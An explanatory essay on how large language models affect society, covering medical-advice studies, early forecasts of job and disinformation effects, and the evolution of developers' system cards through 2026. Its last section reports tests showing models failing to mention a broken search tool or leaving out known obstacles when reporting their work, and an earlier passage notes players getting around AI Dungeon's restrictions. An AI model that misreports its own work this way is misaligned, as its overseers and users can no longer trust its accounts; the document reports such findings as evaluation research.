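# The societal impact of large language models and the case for structured disclosure

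## Large language models and what counts as an effect on society

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. A program that does this well enough can also write, answer questions, produce software and operate other programs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, run on these models, and so do many search engines, writing aids and programming tools. People use them for help with homework, contracts, medical symptoms and loneliness. Nobody designed the models for each of these uses individually, so researchers have had to find out much of their effect on society after people began using them.

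### How developers build a model

The developer, meaning the organisation that trains and releases a model, first gathers text from across the internet, removes duplicates and some of the harmful material, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. After "the patient has a high", for example, it might give "temperature" a probability of 0.4 and "ladder" almost zero. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

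Leading developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes the model at this stage as still only a "general-purpose" next-word predictor. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training makes it useful. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.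 Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps most on hard problems.

The public usually uses language models as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, which have included GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web search. A model becomes an agent when software lets it plan, keep notes and use tools such as a browser. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, while others keep the weights private and sell access, often to firms that build their own products with the model. The firm behind a medical app may therefore know little about how the model inside it was developed. Researchers call a general model that supports many applications a foundation model; the term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model".

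A large language model's breadth and its failures both come from how it is trained. Engineers don't write rules for translation or diagnosis. To predict the next token in a medical textbook, a contract and a chess column, the model has to capture something about medicine, law and chess, and nobody lists these subjects beforehand. The tasks a model can be made to do, including those nobody planned, make up its capability surface. Even its makers see only part of this surface, because no one can fully anticipate an ability until the model receives the input that calls for it. Liao and Vaughan call this "capability unpredictability".

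Large language models are trained to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be likely. They also do worse in languages with little text online, because they have less data to learn from. Two requests with the same meaning can get different replies, since each answer depends on the exact words that came before it and on some random choice among probable tokens. Post-training reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting profile of abilities "jagged" because a system may pass a hard examination and then fail at a simple task.

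### Abilities and users in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, reported that the leading systems could converse fluently in many languages, write working code for well-defined tasks, produce realistic images and answer graduate-level science questions. They also listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including mathematics that needs new insight. Parts of that list are now out of date. The strongest models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 line, have solved open mathematical problems, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

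Use of large language models has grown along with their ability. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from DoNews, relayed these figures from a Bloomberg story on December 3, 2026. In February, the company's figure for weekly users had been 900 million.

### Four links between a model and a harm

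Powerful models and a billion users do not by themselves show that the effects on society are large. Linking a model to a harm requires establishing four separate things: what the model can do, who has access to it, how those people use it, and what changes as a result. A chatbot that gives medical advice is a good example to follow through all four, because researchers have studied each one, though not equally well.

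*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) tested models' diagnostic ability on 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital, each rewritten in six styles, including anxious, over-polite, poorly educated and dialectal. On the Chinese versions, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon named the right diagnosis between 96.7% and 99.1% of the time, and style made a difference of less than three percentage points for any of them. These models are generally sensitive to wording, but that weakness nearly disappeared here. The conditions were favorable, though. Xia kept only cases with a complete record and a definite diagnosis, the prompt named the hospital department, and every rewritten version preserved the clinical facts, so no patient forgot to mention a symptom.

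A chatbot can diagnose well and still be poor at triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In a test that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. Such scores depend partly on the design of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models averaged 63.6% under a constrained question format and 70.1% with more natural questions.

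A model's effect on society also depends on who can use it. If a hospital restricted a model to its doctors, the model's weaknesses with lay users would hardly matter, but in practice almost anyone with a phone can ask a model for advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, though this is the company's own count and outsiders cannot easily check it. In an independent survey of 1,343 US adults in February and March, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice. Who these people are matters as much as how many there are, because those without a family doctor may have no other opinion to compare with the chatbot's.

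The third link is use, and people can still do poorly with a model that scores well on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a model, while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models also gave people no measurable advantage in choosing what to do.

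In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room.

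Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all old by now. Newer models may be much better at drawing out a missing symptom, so the size of the gap today is an open question. Xia's near-perfect scores don't resolve it, because a test that includes the whole record leaves out the step at which Bean's participants failed.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A second AI model rated about one in five as high-risk. When the model was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Earlier conversations matter because advice on heavy lifting, for example, is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who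 mentioned recent surgery a month ago. These rates should be treated with some caution because the volunteers are not a representative sample, no clinician graded the answers, and each conversation took the score of its worst reply, which gave long conversations more chances to fail.

Even a perfectly accurate risk rating would not measure the fourth link, which is what changes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say explicitly that they measured risk, not realised harm. People may ignore the advice they read or ask a pharmacist, whether the advice is good or bad. The polls in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) suggest that chatbots have not stopped Americans from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults had consulted a professional for health information in the past year. They also suggest that some people use AI because care is hard to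 get. For those people, the fair comparison is with no advice at all, and a mediocre chatbot might leave them better off.

There is almost no evidence on how chatbots affect health itself. *Patient use of AI chatbots* (Hutnyan, 2026) describes what medicine knows about patients who use AI on their own initiative as "next to nothing". Most research has studied other questions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies, and 137 of them had no participants other than, in some cases, people who rated the chatbot's answers. This gap is worrying because 40 million people ask chatbots about health each day, so even a one-in-a-million rate of serious harm, or of lives saved, would mean 40 cases a day. Nobody seems to have measured either rate.

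### Model-level evaluations and society-level effects

In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) distinguish what evaluators can examine in a "base system", one with no predetermined application, from what they can examine only among people and in society. They list seven categories for base systems, including bias and privacy, and five for society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

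A base-level, or model-level, evaluation measures a model's own properties apart from any particular use. A society-level effect is a change in people or institutions that use of the models causes, such as lost jobs or changed opinions. For example, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats measuring skewed associations in a model's output as base-level work, while showing that such skew leads to systematic discrimination requires a study of society. An evaluator can measure the associations in an afternoon with a list of prompts. To show discrimination, someone has to find the employers or landlords who used the model and work out what they would have decided without it.

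The line between the base system and its effects on society is not exact. Solaiman and colleagues put the energy used in training and the working conditions of data labelers on the base side, because an evaluator can study both without knowing how anyone will use the model. Yet these are effects on the world even if no one ever uses the chatbot. The paper's definition of social impact also concentrates on "active, measurable, harmful impacts", which is useful for finding problems but a poor basis for judging the overall effect. The account should also include benefits, such as useful advice given at midnight to a patient who had nowhere else to go.

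### Three sources of harm

Harms also differ in their causes. Some come from a model's abilities, when a user misuses them to defraud someone or break into a computer. Others come from its limitations, when it invents a fact or serves one group worse than another. Still others come from ordinary successful use, when nobody means any harm but a translator loses her clients or a student stops learning to write. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment.

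The distinction matters because better models can reduce some of these harms while increasing others. A model with better biological knowledge makes fewer medical errors, but it can also be more useful to someone who wants a weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that risk. Better models also give employers more reason to replace people and users more reason to stop checking the output. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a model is getting safer. Dependence falls under two of the sources, since people who rely on a chatbot because it is usually right are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

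### Disclosure and the kinds of evidence

Developers hold much of the information that would connect these links. The main public document they publish with a model is the system card, which describes the model's abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Shorter or older versions are called model cards. Reuel and colleagues observe that many people deciding whether to adopt a model rely on the card because rerunning the tests takes computing power.

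Model cards vary in what they include, so readers often cannot compare two developers, or one developer's models from different years. Under structured disclosure, a proposed remedy, developers would publish a fixed list of items in a fixed format on a regular schedule. The list could cover a model's users and the consequences of its use as well as its test scores.

Evidence on effects comes from several sources, none of which covers every step from a model's abilities to their consequences. Predictions came first, including those from a 2020 workshop on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released that year. Developers' own accounts are first-party evidence, which the developer produced or reported; third-party evidence comes from someone independent. Tests of models, by either party, mostly measure what the models can and cannot do. Experiments on people can show how a model affects a decision or an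 opinion, usually over minutes or weeks. Usage data, which record who uses a model, for what and how much, cover far more people but seldom follow them after the conversation ends. Incident reports start from a harm or near miss attributed to an AI system, but it is hard to establish whether the model caused it and how often similar events go unreported.

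## What was predicted before the models were widely used

Before hundreds of millions of people used chatbots, researchers had few effects to observe, so they predicted effects from what the models could do. Such predictions are weaker evidence than measurements. How much weight a prediction deserves depends on the facts behind it and on whether it is specific enough to be proved wrong. The best-known predictions date from 2020 to 2023. The last of them came out after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but before anyone had much data on its effects.

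### The 2020 workshop on GPT-3

On October 14, 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then a few months old. Their fields included computer science, linguistics, philosophy, political science and cyber policy. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), published the following February, summarizes the discussion.

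The rule may have made people more candid, but it also makes the summary harder to weigh, because readers can't tell whether a remark about disinformation came from a specialist or a remark about OpenAI came from an employee. The two published accounts also differ. Lynch (2021) wrote in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, a short article for the Stanford institute, that participants agreed GPT-3 was "edging closer" to general intelligence. The longer summary records no such agreement. It quotes one participant who called GPT-3 "completely alien" and thought it was at least reasonable to ask whether the model was artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn anything a human can.

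Much of the discussion was about scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (also called weights), while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the request, and participants found it remarkable that this came merely from a larger model and more text. One said the growth in ability "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several expected the growth to continue in much larger models.

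The participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language. Some thought that understanding requires intentions, while others thought that GPT-3 failed even weaker tests, such as coping with inputs designed to confuse it. Some argued that language models pick up accidental correlations and so never learn what causes what. Another participant replied that a large enough body of text contains "natural experiments", from which a model could learn about causes much as economists do. Others doubted that the question mattered, since someone who spoke no French had recently won the French Scrabble championship. Their doubt was reasonable when it came to predicting effects on society, because an employer deciding whether to replace a copywriter will judge the model by the copy it produces.

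One participant said that GPT-3's large "capability surface" made it hard to list all its uses and to make them safe. OpenAI gave people access only through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Participants noted that this let OpenAI restrict uses more easily than if it had published the weights. They left open who should get access, and how a large outside community could "red-team" the model, or probe it for flaws and possible misuse.

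Participants did not expect this control to last. They suggested that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and most agreed that the leaders should use that time to set norms for the field. Proposals included giving universities more computing power and passing a law requiring disclosure when AI has generated a text. Someone also asked how to measure whether language models were benefiting society. Participants generally agreed that this was difficult and important, but the summary includes no proposed metric.

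Participants disagreed about disinformation. One doubted that the risk was large, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had made the public more wary. People might also remain cheaper than machines for writing propaganda. Others thought automation would be far cheaper than training and paying writers. The participants agreed that someone should study the costs. One participant imagined future models that could be highly persuasive on any subject. Another suggested that platforms might no longer be able to recognise disinformation from the text and would have to rely on metadata, the information attached to a post.

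GPT-3 also showed racial, gender and religious biases. One participant compared the problem to content moderation, where online platforms disagree about much but all act against child pornography and serious threats of violence. Some said companies like OpenAI lacked the standing to decide for society which biases to remove. The group discussed nine possible remedies, including filters on the model's output and training on human feedback, and considered none of them a complete solution. Human feedback raises the question of whose feedback to use, and a filter that blocks slurs can silence groups that have reclaimed those words.

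Participants observed that jobs involving text range from creative writing, which people often enjoy, to content moderation, which can traumatise the people who do it. They therefore asked which jobs models should take over, as well as which they could. One participant warned that leaving the choice to companies would probably have bad consequences. Participants also expected models to change how students write essays. The summary contains no estimate of how many jobs might be lost.

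### Why particular abilities are hard to predict

The participants were confident that models would improve but could not say what the improved models would do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explained why both attitudes were reasonable. A model's average penalty for mispredicting the next token is roughly proportional to C^(−b), where C is the amount of computing power and b is a positive constant. Each tenfold increase in C therefore cuts the penalty by about the same percentage, provided that the model and its training data grow in step. This relationship, called a scaling law, makes a large model a safer investment, because the developer can estimate the improvement before paying for it.

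A particular ability can still appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

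Part of such a jump can come from how the test is scored. If a sum counts only when all three digits of the answer are right, and the errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 20% of the time scores 0.8%, while one that gets each digit right 93% of the time scores 80%. A forecaster who saw only the final scores would miss the steady improvement in accuracy per digit. Forecasting is still difficult in practice, however, because many uses also need the whole answer to be right.

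Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, to show how an ability can go unnoticed until someone tries it. Nobody had built the models for this task, and the researchers thought no language model should perform it. They used records from Florida and compared the models with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. The largest model was right 63% of the time and COMPAS 66%. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

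This ability could do harm only if a court used the model, and Ganguli and colleagues said that language models were not typically, or not yet, used for this purpose. They did give an example of users getting around a restriction. The fantasy game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

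### A taxonomy of risks

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to list the ways language models might cause harm. They held internal workshops, reviewed the literature and published a first version of the list in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). A later version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), sorts the risks into six areas. It calls a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. The paper gives the total as 21 risks, but its headings list 20, ten observed and ten anticipated.

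| Risk area | Examples of "observed" risks | Examples of "anticipated" risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes; worse performance in some languages | None listed |
| Information hazards | Leaking phone numbers from the training text | Correctly inferring private traits |
| Misinformation | False medical or legal advice | None listed |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation | Fraud, malicious code, surveillance |
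| Human-computer interaction | Assistants presented as female, which reinforces stereotypes | Overreliance, manipulation |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Energy and water use | Inequality, worse jobs, lost income for artists |

"Observed" often meant that a model had produced a worrying output, not that a person had been harmed. The evidence for harm from bad medical advice, for example, included a test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether an invented patient should commit suicide, and it answered that he should. The evidence for cheaper disinformation included no data on what propagandists spent. It was that people could not tell machine-written fake news from the human kind, and that a student had used GPT-3 to write convincing examples.

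The taxonomy also gives no probabilities or dates, so events could hardly prove it wrong. It works better as a checklist for people designing tests and collecting reports, but it has a large gap. Weidinger and colleagues covered conversational agents in general but left out the risks of particular applications, such as psychotherapy chatbots.

Citing evidence from industrial robots, they considered widespread unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. They worried more that few of the new jobs would be well paid and many would be poorly paid, such as moderating a model's output. The comparison with robots is a weak basis for the unemployment prediction, because a factory has to buy and install a robot, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in a minute.

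### Scoring jobs for exposure

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the share of Americans' work that language models could affect. Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI. The team scored tasks for "exposure" using O*NET, a database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality.

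Human raters and GPT-4 each assigned tasks to one of three main categories:

- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could halve the time. Translating a text is an example.
- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone could not, but additional software built on the model could. Prescribing allergy medication falls here, since the model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription while a doctor made the decision.
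- **E0, no exposure:** neither would halve the time at equal quality. Repairing faulty products is an example, because it takes hands.

In the main measure, an E1 task counts fully and an E2 task counts half. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its exposure is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 40%. On this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% exposure, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50%. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Dishwashers and stonemasons were among the 34 occupations with no exposed tasks.

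The 19% figure depends heavily on the half weight given to E2. If only E1 tasks count, the human ratings put 3% of workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed. If E2 tasks count fully, the share rises to as much as 49%. Both figures assume the same models, so the gap reflects assumptions about software, most of which did not yet exist.

The ratings were also uncertain. The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and few of them could have known the occupations firsthand. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of tasks when deciding whether a chatbot alone would be enough. But each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters marking that many at random would agree about 75% of the time.

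Above all, exposure does not mean job loss. If translators need half the time, a firm might employ half as many, or cheaper translation might attract enough new work to keep them all busy. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they did not predict when employers would adopt the technology. They also told raters to imagine a model that could handle about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it, limits that current chatbots do not have. The scores therefore probably understate what models can now do, but they could still overstate what employers will do with them. Checking that requires measurements of employment and pay, which came later.

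### Is machine-written propaganda cheaper?

The workshop's question about the cost of disinformation was easier to turn into a calculation. Weidinger and colleagues had already suggested that automation might cost less if a model wrote hundreds of samples and a person picked the good ones. Researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory held another workshop in October 2021, which informed *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). An influence operation is an organised and often covert attempt to sway opinion, for instance through fake social media accounts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) then compared the cost of writing short posts with and without a model.

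Suppose a propagandist pays writers a wage of w dollars an hour and each writes L posts an hour. A post then costs w/L. If a model writes the drafts and a person reviews them a times faster than writing from scratch, the reviewer gets through aL drafts an hour. When only a share p of the drafts is usable, this yields aLp posts an hour. Ignoring the cost of computing, a post now costs:

w/(aLp)

If a writer earns $10 an hour and writes five posts an hour, each post costs $2.00. If reviewing a model's drafts is five times faster than writing and half the drafts are usable, a reviewer on the same wage checks 25 drafts an hour and keeps 12.5 on average, so each post costs $0.80.

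The model saves money whenever w/(aLp) is less than w/L, which simplifies to p > 1/a. In the example, the break-even point is p = 0.2, or one usable draft in five. The wage and the writing speed cancel out, so badly paid writers do not change the break-even point unless computing costs are significant. Musser's full formula includes those costs. If IC is the computing cost of one draft, each usable post costs:

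(w/(aL) + IC)/p

Musser put IC between $0.0006 and $0.024. Even the higher figure raises the cost in the example only from $0.80 to about $0.85.

The example assumes an expensive workforce. Musser estimated, mainly from reports about Russian operations, that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. These estimates put the average cost of a human-written post at $0.44. He did not know how much faster reviewing a post would be than writing one, so he tried values of a from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers using AI. Over 10,000 random combinations, the average break-even point was p = 0.25, and 95% of the values fell between 0.12 and 0.51. In one experiment he cites, GPT-3 wrote 18 articles to match known propaganda, and 16 were relevant to the intended claim. Counting every relevant article as usable is generous, but the resulting share of 89% is far above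 the break-even point.

Musser's calculation mostly supports the participants who expected automation to be cheaper, though the savings are modest. If three quarters of drafts were usable, an operation would save about $3 million on 10 million posts, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The sceptics' view fits the cheapest operations better. At the lowest wage and highest writing speed, a human-written post costs about six cents, while a machine-assisted post would cost about seven with a = 5, p = 0.5 and the highest computing cost.

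Musser also tested whether developers could prevent misuse by controlling access. If the only available model were a monitored one whose drafts were usable 75% of the time, the developer would have to catch misuse in about 4% of outputs to make human writers cheaper. But if propagandists could download a slightly worse model, with 70% of drafts usable, monitoring could add no more than about $740,000 on average to the cost of 10 million posts, because beyond that they would switch to the downloadable model. How well one company's controls prevent misuse therefore depends on what other companies release.

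Musser deliberately counted only the cost of a propagandist's writing. An operation also needs accounts that platforms do not shut down and ways of getting posts in front of readers, and these may cost more than the writing. If writing took a fifth of the budget, the 60% saving in the example would reduce total spending by only 12%. The calculation also excludes quality, which could favour the model because fluent text would lack the odd phrasing that often exposes foreign propagandists.

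The most important omissions are whether people see the posts and whether they believe them. A post has no effect, whatever it costs to produce, if nobody reads it or if its readers dismiss it. Musser cites research suggesting that exposure to influence operations has had relatively small effects. Producing ten times as many posts might therefore achieve very little, or it might matter if the posts were also more convincing. Finding out which is true requires experiments on persuasion and investigations of real operations, and researchers have since done both.

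### What foresight can and cannot show

A prediction is most useful when it gives a condition someone can check. Musser's break-even point is a good example, because a researcher can time reviewers and count usable drafts. The workshop's estimate of a six- to nine-month lead was also specific enough to test. Ganguli and colleagues found that developers in countries including China, South Korea and Israel produced a burst of models of similar size about a year after GPT-3's announcement. The estimate looks about right if counted from the workshop, and slightly short if counted from the announcement.

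Knowing what a technology can do is not enough to predict whether people will use it that way. Musser gives the example of deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI. In 2018 some analysts expected a wave of deepfakes from Russia, but these remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. People often keep using familiar methods even when a new one would be cheaper. Organisations can also have reasons to resist savings, for example when a department's standing depends on the size of its staff.

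Warnings can also change the outcome. If a developer restricts a model because researchers predicted misuse, and little misuse follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the model with a similar one without the restriction, and such a model is rarely available.

Many of these predictions came from people who worked for developers. They had early access to the models and often knew them better than anyone outside, but they also had a stake in how important and manageable the technology appeared. One participant in 2020 suggested that giving many groups access through an API could provide an early signal of changes in society. Outsiders can see that signal only if the developer shares its usage records.

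## How developers have described their own models since 2019

System cards, and the release documents that came before them, are best read as testimony. Like the company researchers who made early predictions, the developers who write them have inside knowledge and a stake in how the model appears, and they also choose what to mention. Between 2019 and 2026 these documents grew much longer and their subject changed. The change is easiest to follow through five topics: false statements, bias, persuasion, jobs and the environment.

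### GPT-2 and the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released two intermediate versions that year and the full model in November, an approach it called staged release. Each pause gave researchers time to look for misuse before a stronger version came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what they found.

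Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news text written by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, so the last doubling in size made little difference. Credibility is at best an indirect measure of persuasion, because a story can be credible without changing anyone's mind. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for them.

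OpenAI also built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this rate too low to rely on the program alone, and a calculation supports that judgment. If the model wrote 100 out of 10,000 news stories and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both human and machine-written stories, it will flag 95 of the model's stories and 495 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged stories will be false positives.

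When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may not be the reason, because two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could therefore get such a model three months before OpenAI released its own. This makes it more likely that few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, or that it wasn't good enough to be useful to them, although three months is a short time to wait for evidence.

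OpenAI gave the other topics less attention. It ran small exploratory tests for bias. In the model card, it warned that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and advised against any use that needed the text to be true. It did not measure effects on jobs or the environment.

### The broader-impacts section of the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and has a "Broader Impacts" section that covers misuse, bias and energy. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, had begun that year to ask authors about the consequences of their work.

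"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, examines bias more carefully than any other social impact. The researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested, and the average lean toward them grew when the opening described the worker as "competent". The researchers also had the model continue phrases about people of different races and scored the vocabulary as positive or negative. Text about Black people scored lowest in five of the seven model sizes. The researchers cautioned that a passage about slavery will contain negative words whether or not it is prejudiced.

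In its discussion of misuse, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a test of whether people could tell short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones. Readers were right about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention. Like the credibility ratings for GPT-2, this test measures persuasion only indirectly.

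OpenAI's researchers estimated that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost a few cents. They also published the amount of computing used in training, about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The training figure was more useful to outsiders than the electricity estimate because they could build on it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) combined it with details of the chips to estimate that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity.

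The broader impacts section of "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" did not discuss jobs or treat false statements as a problem for ordinary users, although the paper reported elsewhere that GPT-3 answered about 71% of the questions in one trivia test correctly after seeing some examples. In 2020, when few people were asking language models about their health, the researchers apparently thought of falsehood mainly as something a malicious user would want.

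### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card of about 60 pages. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model before its release. The card covers false statements, bias, influence operations, privacy, jobs and overreliance, along with weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that a model might seek power. No later OpenAI system card has covered social and catastrophic risks as evenly.

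OpenAI now measured its models' false statements, which it divided into "open-domain" hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, and "closed-domain" ones, in which a model contradicts or adds to a text it was given, as when a summary includes a fact that the article lacks. GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding the first kind and 29 points better at avoiding the second. A reader who doesn't know GPT-3.5's scores cannot work out how often GPT-4 was wrong. OpenAI also wrote the tests itself.

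OpenAI gave less quantitative evidence on bias for GPT-4 than it had in 2020. It acknowledged that the model could reinforce stereotypes and gave examples, but no rates. It relied on testers' impressions to judge how persuasive the model was. These suggested that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. Musser's cost calculation was also based on a human editing a model's drafts, but OpenAI did not report how many drafts were usable.

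OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 or its successors "may lead to the automation of certain jobs", and named legal services as one field that might be affected over time, but it did not estimate how many jobs or how soon. It disclosed less about environmental impact than it had in 2020. It withheld the model's size, hardware and training computation, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, so nobody outside the company could repeat for GPT-4 the calculation that Patterson and colleagues had done for GPT-3.

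### The cards of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, opens with the seven points about the launch's safety that the company considers most important. They include the model's cyber capabilities, its resistance to users who try to get around its safeguards, and the difficulty of monitoring its reasoning. None of the seven concerns jobs, bias, energy or political persuasion. The table of contents lists no heading for any of those subjects in the first nine chapters, and the tenth chapter assesses severe risks.

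Only one of the five topics, false statements, has its own chapter. OpenAI tested for them using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counted how often GPT-6 Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations were unusually hard, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use.

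OpenAI also tested whether its models misreport their own work, a kind of false statement that hardly existed when models only wrote text. In one test, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6.2 models lost some of this progress. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the November card, OpenAI found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

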